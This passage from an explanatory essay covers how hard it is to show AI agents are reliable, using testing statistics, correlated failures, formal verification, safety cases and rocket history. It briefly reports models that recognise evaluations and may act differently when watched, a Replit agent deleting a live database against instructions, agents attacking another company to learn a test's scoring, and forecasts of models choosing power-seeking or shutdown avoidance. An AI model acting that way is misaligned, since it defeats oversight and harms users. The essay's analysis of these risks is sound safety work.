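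Progress was clearer elsewhere. Newer models gave more realistic estimates of their overall chance of success, and they broke fewer rules in the customer service tasks, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. On GAIA, however, the newest models were no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, and some were worse. That is a handicap in a long task, because an agent has to suspect a mistake before it can fix it.

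Agents can fail less often even when their reliability scores stay nearly flat, because the scores are meant to be independent of accuracy. An agent whose accuracy rises from 60 to 90 per cent fails only a quarter as often, even if its robustness score stays the same. The study also covers only two sets of tasks, with one way of running the agents on each.

### Whether one mistake leads to another

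In the step model, mistakes are unrelated, but a mistake can make the next decisions harder, as the shop agent's duplicate orders of oat milk did. Syed and colleagues describe how a false belief can lead to a wrong action and then affect later steps, but they don't measure how often this happens.

If mistakes generally made further mistakes more likely, one might expect the hazard to rise during a task. Hamilton found that it fell, and concluded that models get better as they go rather than accumulating errors. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because METR's data record whether an agent completed each task but not when it went wrong, so the falling hazard comes from comparing short tasks with long ones.

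Ord had already pointed out that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a 1 per cent chance of failure at each step, and half are hard, with a 10 per cent chance. The average failure rate at the first step is 5.5 per cent. After 20 steps, the agent has failed most of the hard tasks, so the rate among those still going is only about 2.2 per cent, even though the agent hasn't improved at either kind.

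METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that tasks of similar length do differ this much. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Some evidence also suggests that errors accumulate. The decline over long runs in the simulated vending business would fit with mistakes leading to more mistakes, but an agent might also lose track of a long record for other reasons. To separate these explanations, researchers need to plant a mistake in the agent's record and compare what the agent does next with what it does after a correct entry.

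### Mistakes that agents can repair, and those they can't

An agent that fixes its own mistakes can complete long tasks much more often than p^n implies. If the shop agent checks each of its 100 steps and fixes nine in ten mistakes before they do harm, its error rate falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent a step, and its chance of success rises from 37 to 90 per cent.

An agent can also recover after a mistake has taken effect. Suppose it goes off course with probability 0.01 at each step while on course, and gets back on course with probability 0.2 at each step while off course. In the long run, it is on course for 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.01), or about 95 per cent, of the time, however long the task continues. If its mistakes are so hard to recover from that the second probability falls to 0.01, it is on course only half the time.

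People's success rates may fall more slowly than current agents' as tasks get longer. In METR's data, people succeeded at about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half and more than 20 per cent of those that take 12 hours. A constant hazard would give a success rate of 0.5^8, or about 0.4 per cent, on the 12-hour tasks. (Ord's essay gives 6.25 per cent, but that is the figure for six-hour tasks.) The Weibull distribution with k = 0.37 gives about 22 per cent. Ord suggests that people may correct their earlier mistakes more often, but he also notes that the data combine people of different abilities, which would produce a similar curve.

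Hamilton found that larger models had a lower hazard throughout, but he saw no sign that their k was moving towards the human value. If k reflects error correction, scale alone wasn't improving that ability. His data were limited, particularly for the weaker models, and the mix of tasks also affects k.

The original model still holds for mistakes that nobody can undo. Suppose the agent repairs every other mistake, but at each step has a 0.1 per cent chance of sending money to a fraudster who disappears with it. Over 1,000 steps, its chance of never doing this is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent.

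METR's tasks contain few steps where a single mistake is fatal. METR itself calls the tasks "unpunishing" in a list of how they differ from real ones, which Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*. According to the list, the tasks also involve no interaction with other agents and put little pressure on resources. An agent's time horizon could therefore be much shorter in work where such steps are common. A developer can reduce the danger by requiring a person's approval before an irreversible step, if the agent or its software can recognise the step in time.

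### Copies that fail together

Another way to catch mistakes is to ask several agents. Suppose three agents each misjudge 10 per cent of invoices and the shop accepts the majority's answer. If their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is wrong on only 2.8 per cent of invoices. As with layers of defence, this benefit disappears if the agents all fail on the same cases, and a hundred copies of one model would then do no better than one.

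Real copies of a model share some errors but not all. Rabanser and colleagues found that repeated runs of one model often give different results, so a vote can remove some errors. But when METR gave GPT-5 six independent runs at each task, it failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its time horizon. More copies would probably not have helped much with those. Letting the agents talk to each other can also make results worse, because they may converge on an incorrect view, as Syed and colleagues warn. Agents built on different models should share fewer blind spots, though they may still share some.

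Using copies of the same model also changes how failures are spread over time. Suppose 1,000 shops each use an agent that has a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure on any given day. If the failures are unrelated, about ten shops have trouble each day, and hardly ever more than 20. If every shop uses the same model and the same conditions make all the copies fail, all 1,000 shops fail together on about one day in 100, and none fail on the other days. The average is still ten failures a day, but when the shops fail, there are no unaffected ones to help the others. The owners could also have learned very little about the risk from a long quiet period before the first failure.

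## Why testing cannot show that rare failures are absent

A long run without failures is weaker evidence of reliability than one might expect, even when failures are independent. If the shop agent has the same chance p of a serious failure on each of n test invoices, its chance of passing all of them is (1 − p)^n, as with the steps of a long task. An agent that fails on average once in 1,000 invoices will pass all of 1,000 tests more than a third of the time.

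To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below p, testers need a clean run so long that an agent with a failure rate of p would complete it at most 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The last step works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Statisticians call the result the rule of three.

| Tests without a failure | Failure rate is below | Failures this still allows in a billion uses |
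|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

Even the last row isn't enough to expect a billion uses without a failure. A 95 per cent chance of that requires a failure rate of about one in 20 billion, and supporting that rate takes nearly 60 billion tests without a failure. If the testers see one failure, they need about 4.7/p tests in total, instead of 3/p, to support a failure rate of p.

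The 95 per cent is the chance that an agent with a failure rate of p will fail the test, not the chance that an agent that passes has a lower failure rate. Suppose 90 of every 100 new agents have a failure rate of p and the other ten never fail. On average, 4.5 of the 90 will pass the test, as will all ten that never fail, so nearly a third of the agents that pass will have a failure rate of p.

### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

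Even a very low failure rate matters when many copies of a system run for a long time. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered a critical flight system that fails once in a billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one failure in 30 years, and each aircraft is likely to have many critical systems.

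*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to measure such a rate. If a system has a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, it fails on average once in 10 billion hours, which is more than a million years of running one copy. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years, and a single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

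Their calculation assumes that the failure rate is constant, that testers look only at inputs and outputs, and that tests run no faster than real use. But when a system receives inputs rarely, tests can run much faster than real use. If it receives one input an hour and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to about 32 years. With one input a month, it falls to 16 days. Butler and Finelli set such cases aside because flight control software typically handles ten or more inputs a second.

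Fixing faults during testing doesn't solve the problem, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to turn up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli looked at six programs whose failure rates had fallen as programmers removed bugs. If that trend continued, finding just the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

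Littlewood and Strigini also asked how confident someone should be in a system that has run for t hours without failing. If the failure rate is constant and there is no other evidence, the chance that the system will run for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without a failure, it has a 50 per cent chance of running for another 1,000 without one, and a 10 per cent chance of running for another 9,000. Anyone who wants to be more confident than that needs a good reason that doesn't come from the test.

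*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied similar reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. If the cars killed people at the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20 per cent would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars injured people no more often than human drivers did.

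In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a system safety mailing list discussion, one contributor asked why RAND assumed only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars drove for an hour a day on 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. This is a fair point, but putting 100,000 cars on public roads would be more like launching a product than testing it before launch. Another post objects that developers take many precautions before the first drive, so they start with some confidence and the test miles add to it. Its author still finds calculations like RAND's useful for exposing claims based on far too little evidence.

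### What AI agents do to the assumptions

AI developers can run far more tests than aircraft engineers could in 1993. If each test takes ten seconds, one copy of the shop agent would need almost a year to run three million tests, but 1,000 copies could finish overnight. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back on their earlier work and agreed that cheaper computing had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. They thought other doubts then became more important, such as whether the test equipment works properly and whether the testers can tell right answers from wrong.

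That second doubt is serious for agents, because nobody can read three million records of an agent's work, so a developer will probably have another model judge them. If the judge overlooks half of all failures, three million tests with no reported failures support a failure rate below one in 500,000 instead of one in a million. If it always overlooks a particular kind of failure, no number of tests will reveal it.

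The rule of three also applies only if the test cases resemble real use. Suppose three million tests without a failure support a failure rate below one in a million, and the invoices that the agent mishandles then become 500 times as common. The failure rate could rise to one in 2,000. An attacker who chooses the invoices can push it higher still, so tests with fixed attacks are a poor guide to adaptive ones. Littlewood and Strigini observed that even an operating system's reliability varied greatly between sites, and that nobody knew how to predict reliability at one site from results at another. Rabanser and colleagues mention several agents that looked capable in internal assessments and then failed in use. One of them, a coding assistant from Replit, deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

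The agent must also stay the same. Strictly speaking, the count of clean tests starts again after every change, including a repair. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair can introduce a new fault, possibly a much worse one, and that the only way to gain confidence in it seems to be another long run without a failure. Agents change often because developers replace the underlying model, owners reword the instructions, and many agents keep notes that grow as they work. A failure that depends on a month of notes won't appear in an hour-long test. If the failure rate varies during a job, testers have to measure it separately at each stage, which takes even more tests.

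Finally, the agent has to behave the same way in tests as in use. Language models can often recognise a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that, given a record of a test and a record of ordinary use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test record as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently in it, but if it does, more tests of the same kind only provide more evidence about its behaviour in tests. Some conditions also can't be tested safely at all, such as an agent having the real means to take control.

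### Why separate checks fail together

When one check can't be reliable enough, using several may help, but how much depends on whether they fail independently. Engineers have long hoped to build very reliable software by having separate teams write versions of the same program and using the majority's output. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each fail once in a million runs. If their failures are independent, two or more fail together in about three runs in a trillion. At one run a second, the combined system then has about a one in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. If the failures aren't independent, this chance could be anywhere between zero and about one in 100.

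Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested whether different versions of a program fail independently. They ran 27 versions on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07 per cent of inputs, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Other researchers later confirmed this.

The versions may share errors because their programmers made similar mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini also explain that even versions with nothing in common can fail together, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose the shop uses two separately built programs to catch forged invoices. Nine forgeries in ten are easy, and neither program misses those. On the hard ones, each program has a 10% chance of a miss, regardless of what the other does. Each program then misses 1% of all forgeries. One forgery in 1,000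 gets past both programs (10% × 10% × 10%), which is ten times the rate of one in 10,000 that the owner would expect if she assumed their failures were independent.

In general, let q be the chance that a separately built check fails on a particular input. The chance that two such checks both fail on a random input is

average of q² = (average of q)² + Var(q).

Independence accounts only for the first term. The second term, the variance of q, is nine times as large in the example, and it grows as the inputs differ more in difficulty.

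It's also very hard to test whether checks are independent enough. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably not show them failing together. Engineers who took this as evidence of independence would calculate a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

Developers who use one AI model to check another face the same problem, even if different companies built the models. A second check is still usually worth having, because separately written programs were more reliable together than alone in the experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite. But multiplying the two miss rates will overstate the pair's safety.

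### Forecasting from near misses

Another option is to get more information from each test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Anthropic, did this by measuring how close a model came to failing. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a request that a model has refused may work on another attempt. Jones and colleagues call a request's chance of producing the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. Two requests that a model refuses in a test can have very different elicitation probabilities, such as one in 50 and one in a billion.

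They estimate this probability for each of several hundred requests and use the ten highest values to forecast how high it will get among many more. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one request in n reaches. They found that −ln Q(n) tends to fall as a power of n, so it shrinks by about the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose −ln Q(n) is 8 when n is 100 and 4 when n is 1,000, which means that Q rises from 0.03 to 1.8 per cent. If the pattern continues, −ln Q(n) will be 2 when n is 10,000 and 1 when n is 100,000. Among 100,000 requests, there should therefore be one that causes a failure about 37 per cent of the time, even if the developer saw no failures among the first 1,000.

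In one test, Jones and colleagues used 900 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information to forecast how likely the most effective of 90,000 requests was to succeed. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86 per cent of the time. They also forecast how likely a model was to choose bad options, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, in multiple-choice questions under the instruction most likely to produce that choice. The average error was 0.05, but it rose to 0.14 when no instruction in the sample had made the bad option the more likely choice, which is when forecasts matter most.

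These results show that a developer can sometimes predict a failure before seeing one, which isn't possible with the rule of three. But they come from Claude 3 and 3.5 models, and the simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of requests, though checking this would be extremely expensive. They also assume that requests in testing and in use come from the same distribution, which leaves out attackers who adapt.

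The method also depends on the worst failures following the same curve as the near misses. This is plausible for a model that occasionally complies with requests it should refuse, but much less so for an agent that misbehaves only when it finds a particular opportunity, because its behaviour the rest of the time may not indicate what it would do then.

### What a proof can cover

A proof could cover every case, while testing covers only a sample. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes an approach with three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves that the AI meets the specification according to the model. The verifier may also prove a limit on the probability of harm. The proof covers rare conditions and attackers if the model includes them.

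Formal verification works best for narrow properties of simple software. The shop owner could place a small program between the agent and the bank to block payments above £500 that she hasn't approved. An engineer might well be able to prove that the program always blocks them, however strangely the agent behaves. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is practical only if engineers design a system to suit it, which is much easier for a small program than for a large neural network. But proving that the agent never pays a fraudster would require a mathematical definition of fraud and a model of everything a fraudster might do.

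Critics doubt that anyone can model the world well enough to give this second kind of guarantee. Littlewood and Strigini described the underlying problem in 1993. A proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Bridge builders allow for such errors by building stronger bridges than their calculations require. Software engineers usually can't do the same, because they have no clear measure of the stress on a program. Proofs can also contain mistakes, and in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting evidence on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false.

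Current practice falls well short of the proposal. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) surveyed agents for power grids, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing, and communication networks in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*. They found that all four fields make limited use of formal verification, and that none has safety guarantees suited to it that hold when conditions change or someone attacks the system.

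For the narrow properties, though, a proof can support a claim that tests can't. If there is a 90 per cent chance that the payment program has no faults, there is at least a 90 per cent chance that it will never fail through a fault of its own, however many payments the agent makes. Littlewood and Strigini recommend treating this probability of perfection separately from a failure rate, because the two need different evidence.

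### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can also study a network's internal activity, for example by training a small program called a probe to recognise patterns that accompany false statements. This might help with models that recognise tests, because their internal activity could reveal a problem even when they behave well in the test.

A probe detects whether a known pattern is present. Its result is evidence of safety only if the same pattern accompanies the dangerous behaviour in new conditions. The rule of three also applies. To show that a probe misses fewer than one in 1,000 cases of an agent planning to deceive its owner, researchers would need about 3,000 such cases, and the probe would have to catch them all. If they have to produce the cases artificially, by training models to deceive, they can't be sure that real cases would produce the same internal pattern. Developers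 also have to keep the probe out of training, as with other inspection tools.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It can combine tests, forecasts, proofs and internal evidence. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends that developers make explicit claims, because no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions. For the shop agent, the claim might be that fewer than one payment in a million goes to the wrong account, provided a person confirms every change of bank details.

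A claim that a system is safe is only as good as the evidence for it and the argument connecting the two. Developers may cite their record as evidence. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If a company's last eight releases were all safe, the ninth would have a 90 per cent chance of being safe, provided the releases were similar enough for the comparison to hold. A long test with no failures would raise confidence further, but not dramatically.

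A possible mistake in the argument can matter more than any figure in it. Suppose the developer of a more critical agent argues that it fails once in a billion uses, and reviewers are 95 per cent sure that the reasoning is sound. If it isn't, they think the rate could be one in 1,000. The average of the two rates, weighted by their probabilities, is about one in 20,000, and almost all of it comes from the 5 per cent chance of a mistake. More tests of the kind the developer already ran would hardly change this average unless they also made the reviewers surer of the reasoning.

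In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini said the main change they would make to their original paper was to emphasize such doubts more. If the evidence can't support the required level of safety, they think people should either not deploy the system or deploy it knowing that their confidence is limited. Another possibility is a less strict requirement, at least early in the system's life. They regard accepting one as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which engineers shouldn't disguise by claiming more than their evidence can prove.

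## How new technologies become reliable, and why first versions fail

Step 2 of the argument is that fragility goes away mostly through failure and repair. Engineers have studied this process for decades and call it reliability growth: a system's failure rate falls as people observe failures and fix their causes. Their models roughly estimate how many failures it takes to reach a given improvement.

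### The price of an improvement

The Crow-AMSAA model takes its name from the statistician Larry Crow and the US Army agency where he worked. In this model, the expected number of failures by time t is

N(t) = λt^β.

λ sets the scale. If β is below 1, failures become rarer as testing goes on. The failure rate at time t is the slope of this curve, λβt^(β − 1). The table shows what happens with λ = 1 and β = 0.5.

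| Hours of testing | Failures so far | Failures per hour | Average hours between failures at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.05 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.005 | 200 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.0005 | 2,000 |

The first tenfold improvement costs 90 further failures, and the next one costs 900.

The amount of testing needed to make a system more reliable depends heavily on β. Cutting the failure rate by a factor of k takes k^(1/(1 − β)) times as much total testing time and multiplies the total number of failures by k^(β/(1 − β)). NIST's *Power law (Duane) model* gives 0.3 to 0.6 as the usual range for 1 − β in industrial tests. If 1 − β is 0.6, a system that has failed 10 times will fail about 36 more times before its failure rate falls tenfold. If 1 − β is 0.3, it will fail more than 2,100 more times.

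These estimates are also rough when failures are few. In a NIST example, a system failed ten times during a 1,500-hour test, with three failures in the first 43 hours and only two in the last 700. It averaged one failure every 150 hours over the whole test, but the model's estimate for the end of the test is one every 310 hours. The 80 per cent confidence interval for that estimate runs from 158 to 549 hours, so the system had probably improved, but the size of the improvement was very uncertain.

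In practice the failure rate can fall only so far, even though the theoretical curve falls for ever. *Reliability Growth Management* (2011), a US Department of Defense handbook for weapons programmes, calls this limit the growth potential. It exists because engineers leave some faults alone, such as those in parts they buy ready-made, and a repair rarely removes a fault completely. Suppose they are willing to fix the faults behind 90 per cent of failures, and each fix prevents 70 per cent of the failures that its fault used to cause. Once they have found and fixed all of these faults, 37 per cent of the original failure rate remains (the untouched 10 per cent plus 30 per cent of the other 90).

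The handbook says that the first prototypes of a complex system with major technical advances will "invariably" have serious faults that nobody can foresee early in the design, even if they only combine existing systems. An AI agent that joins a language model to a browser and a payment account fits that description well.

Fitting the curve to agents would be harder than fitting it to radios or tanks. The Department of Defense warns that the curve is misleading if the tests don't resemble real use, and that it doesn't fit when a change makes reliability jump. Replacing the shop agent's language model is such a change. The calculation also holds only if people survive every failure and can fix its cause.

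### How often new rockets fail on their first flight

Rockets are a good test of whether first versions fail, because orbital launches are hard to hide and their outcomes are usually clear. Slingshot Aerospace's *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure* puts the failure rate for new rockets' maiden flights at 45 per cent. There were 259 orbital launch attempts of all kinds in 2024, and the company's *2024 launch failure rate improves despite late losses* lists eight failures, or about 3 per cent. One of the eight was the first flight of KAIROS, a small Japanese rocket, which failed again at the end of the year.

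An older count in the online magazine The Space Review lists 25 successes, 2 partial successes and 21 failures among the first orbital attempts of each rocket family. The writer wanted to correct the belief that most new rockets fail, and these figures narrowly support him.

One reason to treat the 45 per cent figure with care is that "new" can mean many things. The Space Review pointed out that more than a third of the rockets on one such list could be traced to earlier designs, and some were converted military missiles. A rocket with no such predecessor presumably does worse than the average.

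Another reason failure rates fall is that bad rockets disappear from the record. The Space Review found that for at least their first eight launches, new rockets failed at twice the overall average of 6 per cent or more. It attributed the later improvement as much to new companies going out of business after a second failure as to learning. In a hypothetical group of 100 new rockets, suppose half fail 80 per cent of the time and half fail 10 per cent of the time. On the first flight, 45 of them fail. If every company whose rocket fails gives up, 10 bad rockets and 45 good ones fly a second time. About 23 per cent of those flights fail, which is half the first-flight rate, even though no company has learned anything.

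The sample is also small. Seradata's *Maiden flights are becoming more reliable* based its title on 3 failures in 10 first flights of brand-new rockets since 2000, so the true failure rate could easily be anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent.

There is still good evidence that experience improves reliability. The Aerospace Corporation, which advises the US government on space, analysed more than 800 American and European launches and found that reliability growth was one of the biggest influences on whether a launch succeeds. *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, by Cross and Vesely, reports that new launchers have failed far more often in early flights than formal risk assessments predicted. Those assessments typically describe a mature rocket, from which testing and use have already removed many causes of failure. Developers writing a safety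 case for a new agent could easily make the same mistake of treating it as mature.

New rockets fail roughly 7 to 15 times as often as rockets in general, but the launch record doesn't support the claim that first versions usually fail. This ratio may not apply to other technologies, since rockets have unusually thin safety margins and most can't return for repairs when something goes wrong.

### Three first attempts

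The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds after lift-off on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, with four scientific satellites on board. An inquiry board led by Jacques-Louis Lions traced the failure to software that engineers had reused from Ariane 4, an earlier rocket with a good record.

The software ran in the units that tracked the rocket's motion, and one routine helped to align those units before launch. On Ariane 4, the routine kept running for about the first 40 seconds of flight so that the ground crew could quickly restart a countdown that had stopped late. It had no use after lift-off on Ariane 5, but the engineers left it as it was. The routine converted a number that depended on horizontal speed into a format that can't hold anything above 32,767. The number stayed well below that limit on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed about five times as fast, and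 the number overflowed.

The backup unit shut down first. The main unit, which ran the same software, followed within a tenth of a second and sent an error report. The flight computer read the report as flight data and turned the nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that hadn't happened. The rocket veered into the airstream and broke apart.

Seven conversions in the software could overflow like this. The engineers had protected four and left three unprotected to save computing time, believing those values could never get too large. Nobody tested the unit on a simulated Ariane 5 flight path before the launch. Investigators reproduced the failure when they ran that test afterwards.

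This was a simple case of distribution shift, and the two identical units failed together, as copies of an agent might. The rocket's second flight also went wrong, as did the first flight of a more powerful version in 2002. But the repairs eventually worked, and the rocket had 82 successful launches in a row between 2003 and 2017.

The Apollo 11 Moon landing in July 1969 was also a first attempt, but NASA had rehearsed nearly every part of it. Robotic spacecraft had already made soft landings on the Moon. Astronauts had tested the lunar lander in Earth orbit, and two months before the landing the crew of Apollo 10 flew one to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface. The programme had also already suffered a disaster in 1967, when a fire during a launch-pad test killed three astronauts and forced a redesign.

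Something unforeseen still happened during the descent. A radar that the crew didn't need at that point flooded the guidance computer with signals, and the computer raised a series of overload alarms. Its programmers had designed it to restart when overloaded, drop the less important jobs and keep steering. A few weeks earlier, the flight controllers had wrongly called off a simulated landing over a similar alarm, and had then drawn up a list of alarms that were safe to ignore. For most of the descent, the crew could also have aborted the landing if they had been in doubt.

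Ariane 5's designers assumed that an error in a guidance unit meant broken hardware, so their software responded by switching the unit off. Apollo's engineers didn't foresee everything either, but their software kept doing the essential work when their expectations turned out to be wrong.

In 2021, NASA's Parker Solar Probe became the first spacecraft to enter the Sun's outer atmosphere, the corona. Engineers could not test it in those conditions before its launch in 2018, because nobody can reproduce the corona on Earth. But they knew a lot about the heat, radiation and particles it would meet, and could imitate these separately. For example, they used modified cinema projectors to heat a sensor that sits outside the heat shield. The probe also approached the Sun in stages over more than six years, so engineers could see how well it was working on each pass before sending it closer.

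These three cases suggest that a first attempt can succeed without a full trial if engineers know the conditions the system will face, can predict how it will behave in them, and leave enough slack for what they have missed. Ariane's engineers could have met the first two requirements with a simulation. With only three hand-picked cases, we can't tell how often first attempts succeed.

### What reliability engineers do, and whether it works for AI

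Before turning to AI safety, Steven Byrnes worked as a physicist at an engineering firm that supplied part of the Parker probe's equipment. He doesn't claim to be an expert on high-reliability engineering, but he watched his colleagues do it for years and describes their practice roughly as follows.

- They know exactly what the system should do in every situation that matters.
- They know the conditions it will face, including any attempts to sabotage it.
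- They understand it well enough to predict its overall performance from the properties of its parts, and they allow for parts that fail.
- They compare these predictions with simulations and laboratory tests. The tests produce many measurements, not just a pass or a fail, so a mismatch can reveal something that nobody had thought of.
- They don't count on the system until realistic full-scale tests have matched the predictions too, where such tests are possible.
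- They check every stage of the construction, and they work in an organisation that studies its faults and near misses.

Joshua Achiam, who later became OpenAI's head of mission alignment, thinks AI developers should work this way. In 2021 he wrote on Twitter that they needed only to adopt the best practices of other engineering professions, and that people worried about extinction had made a terrible mistake by rejecting those practices. The next year he called for a proper specification of what AI systems should do, which he imagined as hundreds of pages listing the right behaviour and the acceptable error for each area of use.

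Byrnes replies that the first item on the list is impossible for general AI, meaning a system that can do whatever a very capable person can. His example is an AI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did. In 1994, nobody could have written instructions for running a cloud computing business, because no such business existed. Such an AI would be valuable because it worked out things its builders couldn't specify.

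Byrnes doubts that it would help to give the system a list of things it must *not* do, though such a list looks easier to write. If the system obeys only the letter of the list, it will look for loopholes, however long the list is. If it obeys the spirit, a single line telling it not to do bad things would work just as well. In either case, nobody knows how to make the system's obedience as reliable as a bridge.

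He still thinks AI developers need these practices, which he considers the minimum for anyone trying to make a system work the first time in a very new situation. He guesses that a specification for general AI would have to cover its motives rather than its actions, but admits he has no idea how to write one. He thinks the companies lack the time and the culture to try, and mostly don't even want to.

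Achiam is largely right about the shop agent. The owner can say exactly who may receive money and how much, and the small program between the agent and the bank can enforce those limits. Studying near misses requires no specification. Byrnes's objection is stronger for more open-ended jobs. His point about loopholes fits the behaviour of agents that attacked another company to learn how a test was scoring them. But his second point, that a long list adds nothing for a system that follows the spirit of its instructions, seems too strong. An honest new employee still benefits from a staff handbook, because she can't know from good intentions alone which suppliers the owner has approved.

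### Ordinary paranoia and security mindset

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks robustness also requires an unusual way of thinking. He made this argument in 2017 in two fictional dialogues between Coral, a computer security professional, and Amber, who keeps hoping the problem is easier than Coral says.

MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* points out that a program taking in one kilobyte of data has about 10^2,400 possible inputs. If 10^100 of them make it misbehave, trying a billion random inputs a second won't find one before the end of the universe, but someone who understands the program may find one quickly. The paper adds that any process that searches hard for unusual outcomes can also find such inputs, even without a human attacker.

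Many programmers respond by imagining attacks and blocking each one, which Coral calls ordinary paranoia. For example, they protect a password file by hiding it in a special part of the disk, encrypting it, and hiding the key somewhere else. Adding more keys hardly helps, because an intruder who has found a way to read the disk directly can probably read all of them.

Security mindset, a term Coral takes from the security expert Bruce Schneier, means looking for mistakes in one's own assumptions. The assumption here is that nobody can read the file. The better solution is to store only a hash of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. A thief who steals the file then can't log in with the hashes. A careful designer will hide the file as well, but the system's safety no longer depends on keeping it hidden.

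In the shop, ordinary paranoia would mean training the agent to recognise forged notices of new bank details. Someone with a security mindset would take away the agent's power to change bank details and have the owner ring the supplier. Yudkowsky applies the same idea to advanced AI. He says a system that discovers a powerful new ability should wait for its operator's approval before using it, so that safety doesn't depend on the operator pressing a stop button in time.

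In the sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Amber has invested in a company that builds drones to buy and sell goods in poor countries. Its head, Mr Topaz, plans to think about security once he has a working prototype. Coral replies that nobody can add robustness afterwards. An attacker can use every part he can reach and everything those parts interact with, so the builders have to make all of it robust. They also have to attempt less. Coral estimates that OpenBSD, an operating system famous for its security, does less than a tenth of what the popular system Ubuntu does, because its developers can't examine more code carefully enough.

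Recent evidence goes partly against Coral's view. The best results in the AI Security Leaderboard came from layered defences, some of which developers can in effect bolt onto a finished model. But those tests left out adaptive attackers, who are her main concern.

### Why competition punishes the careful

Coral also estimates that a robust version of something new will take at least two years longer than a careless one, or 50 per cent longer, whichever is less, even with the same people, tools and ideas. A two-year project would take at least three years, and an eight-year project at least ten. She calls this a very optimistic lower bound. Yudkowsky offers no data for the figure, so it is best read as an experienced person's guess.

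She thinks better tools won't remove the gap, because any method that speeds up careful work will speed up careless work even more. If one company launches its shop agent after two years and a careful rival needs three, the first has a year to sign up every shop in town. The shopkeepers can't see the difference between the two agents until fraudsters arrive. By then the careful company may have run out of money or shortened its own schedule to keep up.

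Coral accepts that carelessness is often sensible, because it is cheaper to fix faults as they appear if a product can't destroy anything important. A reader who had worked in fraud prevention went further and defended banks for not adopting everything that security experts recommend, even though they lose some money to fraud every year. The losses are a small share of the banks' costs, so this may be the right choice, but only as long as the losses stay small.

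The "logistic success curve" in the title describes why good advice does little for a project whose chances start out very low. Coral puts the odds against Mr Topaz at a million to one. Good advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to one, and he would still almost certainly fail. The same fivefold improvement would raise another project's chance of success from 15 per cent to about 47 per cent. Coral thinks a project like his needs a founder with security mindset, since an adviser would have to win an argument every time.

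Another reader knew a medical equipment company that had promoted one of its own developers to head of security. The developer took courses and went to hacker conferences, and after some years he could tell good experts from bad ones and hire the good ones. The company became reasonably good at security, so an organisation can learn the skill if it has years to do so and survives its mistakes in the meantime.

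### Is machine learning like computer security?

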